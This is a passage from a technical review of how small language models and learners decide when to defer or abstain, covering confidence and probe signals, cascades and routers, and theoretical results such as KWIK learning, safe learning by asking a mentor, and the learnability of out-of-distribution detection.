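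Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, describe a 2025 comparison by Chuang and colleagues in which probes and perplexity beat stated confidence for small models. Results in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) may explain why. Signals based on an answer's wording were good at finding answers that expressed uncertainty, but did worst on confabulations, which contain no verbal hint of doubt. Of the uncertainty signals the paper compared, those based on internal states detected confabulations best.

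### Stated confidence in marking maths

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, reports a more favourable result for stated confidence. At Khan Academy, an online education organisation, a chatbot discusses a maths problem with a student, and a language model judges whether the student has shown a particular piece of understanding. Burleigh had three experts' judgements on 2,100 of these decisions. A small model made each decision and estimated the probability that it was right. The cascade deferred low-confidence decisions to a larger model from the same company.

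The table gives agreement with the experts' majority as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. AUROC measures how well the small model's stated confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones.

| Small and larger model | AUROC | Kappa, small | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, larger | Deferred | Cost saved |
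|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 13% | 81% |

Haiku costs $1.64 per 1,000 decisions and Opus $9.49, so running Haiku on everything and Opus on 7% costs about $2.30. The cascade's kappa was not statistically distinguishable from Opus's, but Haiku alone was only 0.036 behind Opus, and the cascade closed about half of that gap. The confidence interval also means the cascade could be as much as 0.039 below Opus, which is more than the whole gap. Most of the saving therefore comes from Haiku being nearly as good as Opus at this task.

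Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values in 2,100 decisions, nearly always close to 100%. Burleigh correctly concludes that no threshold could close the gap to the larger model, but deferral still raised kappa from 0.740 to 0.783, closing about 60% of the gap. Deferral couldn't close more of it because the decisions Flash-Lite kept all had a confidence of 99% or more, which left the operator with almost no way to pick out the remaining errors. GPT-5.4 nano's confidence, by contrast, was too low overall, so its cascade nearly matched the larger model but deferred almost half of the decisions.

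Burleigh didn't test unfamiliar inputs. All the decisions came from four maths problems, and the experts were unanimous on 90% of the decisions. On the other 10%, Haiku's AUROC was only 0.620, though the experts' majority answer is also less reliable in those cases.

### Llama deferring to GPT-5

*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RouterXBench, a benchmark that includes tests on new collections of questions. The small model is Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the stronger one is GPT-5. The researchers trained a probe on 12,000 questions from three collections: Alpaca (general instructions), Big-Math, and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). They tested it on other questions from the same collections and on three new ones, Magpie, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The new collections were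 unfamiliar to the probe, but Llama may have seen them in training.

The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether Llama's answer is good enough to keep. For open-ended instructions, an answer is good enough if GPT-5, acting as judge, scored it at least as high as GPT-5's own answer.

| Signal | Familiar collections | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's assessment of itself | 0.500 | 0.505 |
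| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.490 | 0.513 |
| Margin between top two options | 0.520 | 0.497 |
| Max logit | 0.497 | 0.493 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.573 | 0.548 |
| Classifier on a separate text embedding | 0.595 | 0.552 |
| Probe on Llama's hidden states | 0.687 | 0.655 |

The first four signals perform close to chance on the new collections, but they are just as bad on the familiar ones, so novelty can't be the main cause. Wu and colleagues attribute this poor performance to overconfident softmax probabilities, but overconfidence alone wouldn't explain it, because an overconfident model can still give higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

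The choice of model probably matters more. Burleigh cites earlier studies in which stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.513 for GPT-3, 0.627 for GPT-4 and more than 0.7 for several newer large models. Haiku is a newer model, and its 0.857 was on a narrower task. Llama's results are therefore a poor guide to what current small models can do, but they show that an operator can't assume these signals work, even on ordinary questions.

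Some of the errors may also be in the answer key. Wu and colleagues give the example of a question, failed by both models, about which biome has cold winters and pine forests. Both models chose taiga, the northern belt of conifer forest, but the benchmark's answer is deciduous forests. Taiga seems the better answer. Mislabelled questions lower the measured AUROC because confident right answers count as errors.

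The probe averages the hidden states over the question's tokens at each layer, combines the layers with learned weights, and applies a linear classifier. On the familiar collections, a probe using only the last layer had an AUROC of 0.539, and one using a plain average of all layers had 0.680. The earlier layers evidently contain information that the last one has lost or no longer represents in a form a linear classifier can use. The same kind of probe worked less well on a very small model, scoring 0.594 on the new collections for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.671 with 3 billion and 0.662 with 7 billion.

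A probe with an AUROC of 0.655 saves little money if the operator wants most of GPT-5's accuracy. Wu and colleagues measured how often a cascade had to call GPT-5 to close 85% to 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models. Deferring at random would mean calling it on about 90% of questions. With the probe, the cascade still had to call it on about 85% of questions in the new collections and 82% in the familiar ones.

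### Probes on new kinds of question

Before chatbots were common, researchers had asked whether such signals transfer. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang tested a model on a mixture of questions from its training collection and from five others. When it used softmax probabilities to decide when to abstain, the model could answer 48% of the questions with 80% accuracy. With a separate classifier trained to predict the model's errors, it could answer 56% at the same accuracy. The classifier worked better if its training included questions from outside the model's training collection, even if they came from a different source than the test questions.

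In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were good and partly carried over to new tasks, but they were poorly calibrated there.

Wu and colleagues' results help show what has to be familiar. They trained the probe on Alpaca alone, then added Big-Math, and then MMLU. The table gives the AUROC for each training mix.

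| Tested on | Alpaca | Alpaca and Big-Math | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.720 |
| Magpie (general) | 0.728 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| Big-Math | 0.492 | 0.665 | 0.662 |
| MATH | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.739 |
| MMLU | 0.494 | 0.511 | 0.679 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.612 |

The probe trained on general instructions worked equally well on a new collection of general instructions, but on exam questions it was no better than guessing. Adding maths questions to its training data fixed its performance on maths but barely improved it on exam questions. The 0.655 in the earlier table comes from the probe trained on all three kinds of question, and every new collection resembles one of those kinds, so the figure measures transfer to new questions of a known kind. Wu and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain a shared notion of difficulty, but if they do, a probe trained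 on one kind of question doesn't find it.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, found a signal that transferred better, on a much narrower task. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight actions, adds a block of random text, and asks which action belongs to one of the nouns. The researchers trained a probe to read the right action from the hidden states. When the models answered wrongly, the probe was still right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight actions at random. They scored each answer by whether the probe agreed with it:

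*score = probe's confidence if it agrees with the answer, −(probe's confidence) if it disagrees*

If the model answers "wash" and the probe predicts "paint" with 80% confidence, the score is −0.8. Across 16 models, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' own confidence did, by 0.079 AUROC. The probe's confidence alone was no improvement, because a probe can assign high confidence to the right action while the model gives the wrong one.

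The researchers then froze the probes for six of the models and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. The probes' average advantage over the models' own confidence was 0.100, compared with about 0.120 for the same six models under the original conditions. All six probes kept an advantage under each single change. With two changes at once, five did, but the probe for OLMoE-1B-7B did worse than the model's own confidence.

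The task never changed, so this result agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that probes transfer within a kind of question. Under the original conditions, the method's advantage over the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which also takes almost no extra computation, was only 0.025, small enough to be chance. Ravulapalli and colleagues don't report that comparison under shift. The method also needs a probe that can pick the right answer from a fixed list, which is hard to provide for open-ended questions.

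### Names the model has not seen

Language models seem to have an internal signal for unfamiliar names. Ferrando and colleagues searched for it using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden states into many features, each active on only a few inputs. They found one feature that was active mostly on known names and another that was active mostly on unknown names, across all four types of name. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the feature for unknown names was active more often. Amplifying that feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, so the feature can influence whether the model answers.

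Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. The test measured how concentrated a layer's activity is on a few neurons. It needed no labelled examples and only a single pass before the model generates any text. The measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every size, including in a 7-billion-parameter model made by distillation. It separated famous names from obscure real ones equally well, so the signal doesn't depend on invented names looking odd.

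Supervised probes also transferred between athletes, writers, musicians and cities, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the model. The only large drops involved cities, where the question began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When Brzezinka worded the questions the same way, probes trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities. A developer testing a probe could easily mistake the effect of a change in wording for the effect of a change in subject.

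The models' answers barely reflected this signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models declined twice and hedged once. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) similarly reports a signal that separated obscure names from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, but intervening on the model's internal activity failed to control its false answers. A cascade's task is easier because it only has to detect the unfamiliar name and pass the question on.

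### Errors about familiar names

A model can recognise a person's name without knowing the facts about them. Brzezinka had each model answer five times about each of 42 famous athletes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got all five answers fully correct for none of the athletes, and the larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. The judge was strict and penalised some answers just for being cut off, but with a more lenient judge the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. A cascade that deferred only on unfamiliar names would keep the smallest model's answers about famous athletes, even though most of them contain errors.

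For famous names, the concentration measure was no better at finding errors than the entropy of the first token. Semantic entropy over five answers did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, but it was worse than the concentration measure at spotting invented names. An operator could set a separate threshold for each signal, as Li, Sha and colleagues did with images, but would have to generate the extra answers.

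Cheang and colleagues explain why some errors about familiar subjects, which they call associated hallucinations, are hard to detect. Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago in text, so a model may answer that he was born there. It produces this answer much as it would a correct one, by recalling something strongly associated with his name. For a person who wasn't in its training data, the model has no such association to recall.

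To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the predicted answer changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. On LLaMA-3-8B, the detectors found unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but associated ones with only 0.48 to 0.69. After being trained to decline questions, the model declined 82% of those that led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

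Only 16% of errors were associated, but they were concentrated on popular subjects. For the most popular group, 52% of the answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. A cascade that deferred every unassociated error and nothing else would keep 66% of the answers about these subjects, and about one in five of those would be wrong. For the least popular group, it would defer 94% of the questions. The signal is therefore most useful for rare subjects, and a service whose users mostly ask about well-known ones would still return many confident errors.

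### Routers that choose among many models

A router that chooses among many models also needs to predict which of them will answer well. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets, randomly splitting each dataset into training and test questions. The best method improved accuracy by 4% over the best single model, or matched that model at 31.7% lower cost. Several other methods, including a commercial router, did not beat the best single model, though the commercial router had a different set of models to choose from.

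The leading routers performed about equally well, and not much worse than a rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset. This suggests that they mostly learn to tell subjects apart, such as maths from code. They were much weaker at picking out individual questions that few models can answer. When at most three of 20 models were right, two of the leading routers chose a right one only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time. Choosing at random would succeed at most 15% of the time.

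A router that has mainly learned to recognise subjects has little to go on when a new one arrives. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested this by leaving out each source of questions in turn. They scored every answer as

*utility = quality − λ · cost*

and averaged the results over 13 values of λ. One router found the 100 training questions closest in meaning to the new one and chose the model that had done best on them. Its utility on the RouterBench collection was 0.6615, while always using the best single model from the training data gave 0.6618. The nearest questions came mostly from a single other source, which was rarely the most informative one.

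Replacing the measure of meaning with hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B raised the utility to 0.7007. Much of the improvement seems to come from matching questions by answer format. With hidden states, 99.9% of the nearest questions had the same format as the new one, either multiple choice or free text, up from 76.4%. Restricting the original method to questions of the same format raised its utility to 0.6974. Format helps predict how long an answer will be, and therefore its cost. Using hidden states only to estimate costs gave a utility of 0.6965, nearly the full gain. On a second collection, SPROUT, better predictions of quality mattered more. When answers cost nothing (λ = 0), no router beat the best single model on either collection.

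Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found a similar problem with safety routers, which send each request to the model least likely to respond harmfully. They used 393 requests in seven categories and responses from 44 models. The router's predictions of harm had an AUROC of 0.856 with a random split, but only 0.651 when they held out whole categories. Under that shift, tuning mostly made the router send every request to the same model, usually the one that had done best on the training data.

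They also show that the choice of baseline can distort the result. Evaluations often compare a router with the best single model, but some choose that model using test results, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. With two models to choose from and new categories of request, the router's average rate of harmful responses was 22.3%. That was worse than the 18.7% for the better model chosen in hindsight, but slightly better than the 23.0% for the model an operator would have chosen from the training data. LLMRouterBench also chooses its best single model in hindsight, but Bhatti and Vaddina found that this made no difference with its full set of 20 models. Torti and colleagues chose theirs from training data, so hindsight doesn't explain their router's failure on new sources.

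## What can be proved about learners that may say they do not know

Tests of probes and routers can reveal failures only on inputs that someone has collected, but a theorem whose assumptions hold can cover other inputs too. Several theorems cover learners that may abstain or ask for help, as the small model in a cascade does. Whether they apply to a small neural network depends on their assumptions and on how much computation the learner needs.

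### Knows what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines the KWIK framework, in which a learner must either predict accurately or abstain. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, called a hypothesis class. An adversary picks the true rule from this class and then chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", in which case it observes the output, possibly with noise. If any prediction misses by more than ε, the whole run fails. A KWIK algorithm keeps the probability of failure below δ and the number of abstentions below a fixed bound, whatever inputs the adversary chooses.

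The guarantee holds even if future inputs don't resemble past ones. Li, Littman and Walsh wanted it for reinforcement learning, where an agent's choices affect which inputs it sees next. In a cascade, it would mean that the small model almost never gives a wrong answer instead of deferring, and that it defers only a limited number of times over its lifetime.

Their main example is an agent that repeatedly crosses a road network by one of three routes. Each stretch of road has a list of three numbers x, which the agent can see, and its cost is

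*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃*

The true weights are [1, 2, 0], but the agent doesn't know them. Every route includes four stretches of type [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each. The top route adds two stretches of type [0, 0, 1], the middle route adds one of type [1, 0, 0], and the bottom route adds a [0, 1, 1] and a [0, 0, 0]. The routes therefore cost 12, 13 and 14. The agent tries the middle route first because it has the fewest stretches, and learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1.

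An ordinary learner now looks for weights that fit and finds that [1, 1, 1] fits perfectly. These weights give estimates of 14 for the top route, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom. The learner always takes the middle route because its estimate is lowest, so it never learns that the top route's true value is lower.

A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. Since [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], it must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. No combination of the observed lists produces [0, 0, 1], so its cost could be anything. The agent provisionally assumes that this cost is zero, tries the top route, and finds that the assumption is correct. It can now solve for all three weights. With d weights, an agent using this method takes a suboptimal route at most d times.

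Unlike a distance detector, the learner treats an input as unfamiliar, and abstains, when the data and the hypothesis class together do not determine the answer, however near or far the input is from earlier ones. After the first trip, a stretch of type [100, 0, 0] is far from everything the agent has seen, but its cost must be 100. A stretch of type [1, 1, 1.1] is very close to [1, 1, 1], but its cost is unknown because the third weight could be any size.

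If the class of hypotheses is finite and the answers are noise-free, a learner can keep a list of the hypotheses that fit the data so far, predict when they all agree, and abstain when they don't. In one of the paper's examples, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them, so a fight breaks out whenever the first is there without the second. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The answer the learner receives after each abstention eliminates at least one pair, so it abstains at most 89 times, although there are 1,024 possible groups of patrons.

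### The price of never guessing

A learner that refuses to guess may have to say "I don't know" exponentially many times. Suppose an alarm goes off only when every condition on a secret list holds (a rule logicians call a conjunction), and the list comes from 40 possible conditions. A learner that may guess can predict "no alarm" whenever it is unsure. It is wrong only when the alarm goes off, and each mistake shows that the conditions absent then are not on the list. With n possible conditions, it makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 41 here.

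A KWIK learner is not allowed to guess. An adversary can show it cases in which exactly 20 conditions hold, with a different 20 each time. In each case the secret list might consist of exactly those 20, so the learner has to abstain. When no alarm goes off, the learner can rule out that list and its subsets, but none of the other lists of 20. Li, Littman and Walsh give a lower bound on abstentions that grows as 2^(n/2) for n conditions, which is about a million when n is 40. A cascade that could tolerate 41 errors would do much better with the guesser.

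A single artificial neuron can compute a conjunction, and adding hypotheses to a class can't reduce the number of abstentions. The exponential lower bound therefore also holds for any class of neural networks that includes such neurons.

Restricting the class helps. A developer could freeze a network's features and treat only the last layer as unknown, which makes the problem linear, like the road example. With 768 features and noise-free answers, the limit is 768 abstentions for each output. With noise, the best bound in the paper is roughly d³/ε⁴ for d features and a tolerance of ε, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For 768 features and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 4.5 trillion. A real learner might need far fewer, but this upper limit is too large to reassure an operator.

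Both versions also require the true answer to be a linear function of the frozen features. This is the realisability assumption, that the hypothesis class contains the truth. If the cost of a road also depended on the weather, the agent's deduction that [0, 1, 1] costs 2 could be wrong, and the agent would not abstain. A learner that keeps a list of hypotheses will detect when the data have eliminated all of them, but it may make confident errors before then. Li, Littman and Walsh left open the case where the truth lies outside the class.

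### Ambiguity in the training data

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, framed this as an AI alignment problem called "inductive ambiguity identification". The task is to build systems that detect when the training data leave the right answer seriously underdetermined, and consult a person only then.

The agenda illustrates this with what it calls a classic parable. The US army trains a network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and the network does suspiciously well. The Soviet tanks were all photographed on a sunny day and the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to measure brightness. The agenda also gives a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to tell kinds of bug apart on microscope slides. The slides for each kind of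 bug were made on different days, and the classifier had learned to tell them apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

A KWIK learner whose hypotheses included both "tank type" and "brightness" would keep both after training, because both fit every photograph. The two hypotheses would disagree on an American tank in sunshine, so the learner would request the correct label. The CoinRun agent's training was ambiguous in the same way, because both "go to the coin" and "go right" fit all of its training levels.

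Ordinary training keeps only one hypothesis, and in the parable it kept brightness. An ensemble can replace the list of hypotheses, but if all its members learn brightness, they agree about the American tank in sunshine, and the cascade doesn't defer.

Taylor and colleagues also considered Bayesian classifiers and conformal prediction. A Bayesian classifier would report uncertainty about the sunny American tank if it had a variable for how much light matters, but finding the right variables is difficult in practice. Conformal prediction outputs a set of plausible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, and a set with several labels could be a signal to defer. But its guarantee assumes that the order of the data carries no information, which fails if the Soviets start disguising their tanks once the system is in use. A 5% error rate is also too high for the agenda, whose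 goal is systems that eventually make no significant mistakes.

According to the agenda, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of hypotheses and linear functions of a few variables. A 2011 extension by Szita and Szepesvári handles some cases where the truth lies outside the class, but even for linear functions, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

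### An imitator that underestimates its probabilities

Many tasks have no single right answer for a learner to deduce. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a learner that copies a demonstrator whose choices are partly random, in an environment that never resets. The learner keeps a list of models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it considers a model only if that model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all likelier models, where α is a small number the designer chooses.

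The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose:

*P(ask) = 1 − Σ min P(action | model)*

Suppose two leading models predict how a support agent handles an email. One gives 70% to replying and 30% to escalating, and the other gives 40% and 60%. The imitator replies with probability 40%, escalates with probability 30%, and asks for help with the remaining 30%. If the models agreed completely, it would never ask.

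Because the imitator underestimates, its own probability of taking an action can't exceed the demonstrator's while the true model is among the leaders, so it never independently does something the demonstrator would never do. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses the action. If it asks with probability q, the overall probability of any action is therefore at most (1 + q) times what it would be if the demonstrator always chose.

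Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance that the true model ever drops out of the leading set is at most α divided by that model's initial probability. They also prove that queries become rarer over time, and that events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator.

Their toy example is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the agent says yes to each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. That gives 3¹², or about 531,000, possible models. At one point, the leading models gave a particular recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average. Roughly 12,300 steps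 per run involved a client, so it asked for help about 4% of the times it had a recommendation to make. No client quit in any of the runs.

The theorem on queries promises far less than this. It limits the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities to

*(number of actions) · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)*

where w is the true model's initial probability. In the toy example there are 17 actions and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If every model starts with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway, so the bound says nothing about a run of that length. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

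A distilled student is also an imitator, so a developer could apply the same rule to a cascade. Several students would process each input, and the cascade would give each answer the lowest probability that any student gave it. It would then defer with the remaining probability. If one student gave a dog a 99% probability of being a cat and another gave it 60%, the cascade would defer the dog nearly 40% of the time. If both gave it 99%, the cascade would almost never defer.

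Each extra student has to be run on every input, and the theorem still wouldn't apply, because it requires one of the models to match the demonstrator exactly. No small student is likely to do that for a much larger teacher. Cohen and colleagues name this requirement and the difficulty of choosing α as the main weaknesses of their results.

### Ask constantly or meet catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what a learner can achieve when a single mistake may be irreparable. At each step, the learner's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The learner never observes the probabilities, and its only feedback comes from asking a mentor, who shows it the right action for the current input.

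To learn anything from past answers, the learner must be able to transfer them to similar inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call this local generalisation. If the mentor's action for an input x′ is used for x, the loss in safety is at most

*L · ‖x − x′‖*

for some constant L.

Even with this assumption, they prove that a learner that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps can't be safe in general. In the worst case, its chance of catastrophe approaches certainty as the run gets longer, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

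The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and which one is safe does not depend on the other sections. The other action is most dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at the edges, which keeps the danger within the limit that local generalisation sets.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 times in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections never contain a question, and in those the learner can only guess, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the expected number of catastrophes is about 11, and the chance of finishing the run without one is about 0.001%. The proof needs enough sections that the learner can't ask about most of them, but not so many that a wrong action becomes harmless.

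The learner can succeed if the mentor follows a simpler kind of policy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the policy to come from a known class with limited capacity to fit arbitrary patterns, usually measured by the VC dimension or the stricter Littlestone dimension. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't concentrate them on a few points. Under these conditions, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor a question go to zero as the run gets longer.

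The algorithm resembles a cascade with a nearest-neighbour detector. It keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, asks the mentor on a small, random share of steps, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. On other steps it follows one of the better policies, but asks the mentor if the current input is too far from every stored example in which the mentor took the recommended action. The weight updates limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

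The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions in which distance is measured. After T steps, the added risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table gives both quantities after a billion steps. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which would generally make the values larger.

| Dimensions | Added risk, relative scale | Share of steps with a question |
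|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 61% |
| 768 | 0.99 | 99% |

With 768 features, the guarantee is practically useless. A network whose features vary in only a few directions might do much better, but the theorem doesn't imply that it would.

A small network would also need features that satisfy local generalisation. The classifier of cats, trucks and aeroplanes gave dogs and cats nearly the same features. If the features were identical, the distance between them would be zero, and local generalisation would require that treating a dog as a cat does no harm, whatever the value of L. The learner needn't know L or understand the features, but its distance check must use features that satisfy the assumption.

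Computation is another obstacle. The algorithm updates every policy on a list that approximates the whole class, and for VC dimension d and precision ε the list can have up to (41/ε)^d entries. With a dimension of 10 and a precision of 0.01, that limit is about 10³⁶, and neural networks usually have much larger dimensions. The distance check needs much less computation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest replacing it with an existing out-of-distribution detector, but the proof would then hold only if the detector's score behaved like the distance.

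### High reward, and no mentor

The 2024 paper ended with an open question about agents that must also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible. A purely cautious agent could survive by doing nothing useful. But an agent without help can't explore safely, because it can't tell whether an untried action would lead to high reward forever or low reward forever.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that a learner's average shortfall from its mentor's reward can go to zero while its rate of asking for help also goes to zero. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. Some earlier definitions judged an agent only on the situations it reached, so an agent that had ruined its chances of reward could count as successful because nothing it did afterwards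 made any difference.

Their result covers infinitely many possible states. Two earlier guarantees of this kind, both from 2019, assumed a finite number, which lets a learner eventually ask about every state. Under one of them, by Kosoy, the agent can eventually do better than its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The new learner only matches its mentor, and its guarantee again weakens very quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

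*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. The agent begins with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and, for any input, may decline to act. It experiments only where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic, essentially on inputs that are not too unfamiliar. A cascade would likewise have no mentor if an input were as new to the stronger model as to the small one. Declining does little harm when the operator can take another photograph, but a car on a motorway may not be able to decline.

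### When nobody can learn to detect novelty

A learner with a mentor can find out about new inputs by asking, but an out-of-distribution detector usually has to learn from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection learnable for a range of situations if one algorithm, trained without any novel inputs, approaches the lowest achievable error in all of them as its training set grows. The error must approach that minimum at a guaranteed rate that is the same across the range.

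Provably, no algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs in every possible situation, because familiar and novel inputs may overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 2, and novel ones over the numbers from 1 to 3. The detector should accept everything below 1 and reject everything above 2. Between 1 and 2, the right choice depends on how common novel inputs are. If they make up 10% of the total, accepting gives an error rate of 5% and rejecting gives 45%. If they make up 90%, the two figures swap. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot work out which choice to make, however much data it has.

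AUROC doesn't depend on how common novel inputs are, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. For example, the familiar inputs might again be spread over 0 to 2, with the novel ones either between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2. The best score for the first case ranks the lower half as more suspicious and has an AUROC of 0.75, but the same score has an AUROC of 0.25 in the second case.

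Detecting novel inputs can be unlearnable even if they never overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues prove that fully connected ReLU networks, and detectors that apply softmax confidence or energy to their outputs, can learn detection in every case without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, a large enough network can learn it.

Digital pictures meet this condition, but it doesn't help much. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures. Without other assumptions, any picture missing from the training data might be a novel one, so a detector is safe only if it accepts only pictures it has already seen. The theorem also shows that some algorithm could succeed with these networks, but not that ordinary training does. An ordinary ReLU network's confidence can rise as inputs move far from the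 training data.

Fang and colleagues show that detection becomes learnable if the space of inputs is bounded and familiar and novel inputs are always some minimum distance apart. A nearest-neighbour detector then approaches the lowest possible error. Far OOD inputs roughly fit these conditions. Near OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and the paper leaves open whether theory can explain success on them. Together, the results suggest that no single detector will work everywhere.

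### Letting the data decide how many examples are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more favourable results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size to be enough for every situation in the range. The relaxed definition, non-uniform learnability, lets the learner keep collecting familiar examples until it has enough, and that number can differ between situations.

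A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows the difference. The familiar inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to n except one, and the missing number is the novel input. The learner doesn't know n. If it accepts only numbers it has seen, it never accepts the missing one. To wrongly reject fewer than 1% of familiar inputs, it needs about 460 examples if n is 100 and about 4.6 million if n is a million. No sample size chosen in advance works for every n, but a learner that keeps collecting examples will always get below 1% eventually.

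Suppose the familiar inputs are all the decimals between 0 and 1 except one. However many examples the learner collects, almost every point remains unseen, and any unseen point could be the novel one. If the learner accepts them all, it accepts the novel point too, but rejecting them all would mean rejecting nearly every familiar input. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share α of the inputs is novel, no learner can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in every case where familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. When 10% of inputs are novel, this limit is 9%, while a learner that accepts everything has an error rate of 10%.

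This result also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if perfect detection is possible within a class simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. The class of "everything except one point" is more than simple enough, with a VC dimension of 1.

The table summarises what Garov and Chaudhuri prove under stronger assumptions. In every row, familiar and novel inputs are separate.

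| Further assumption | Sample size may vary | Sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of known size | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| Familiar or novel density changes smoothly, within known limits | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| The familiar region is convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
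| The familiar region is convex and the familiar data have a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

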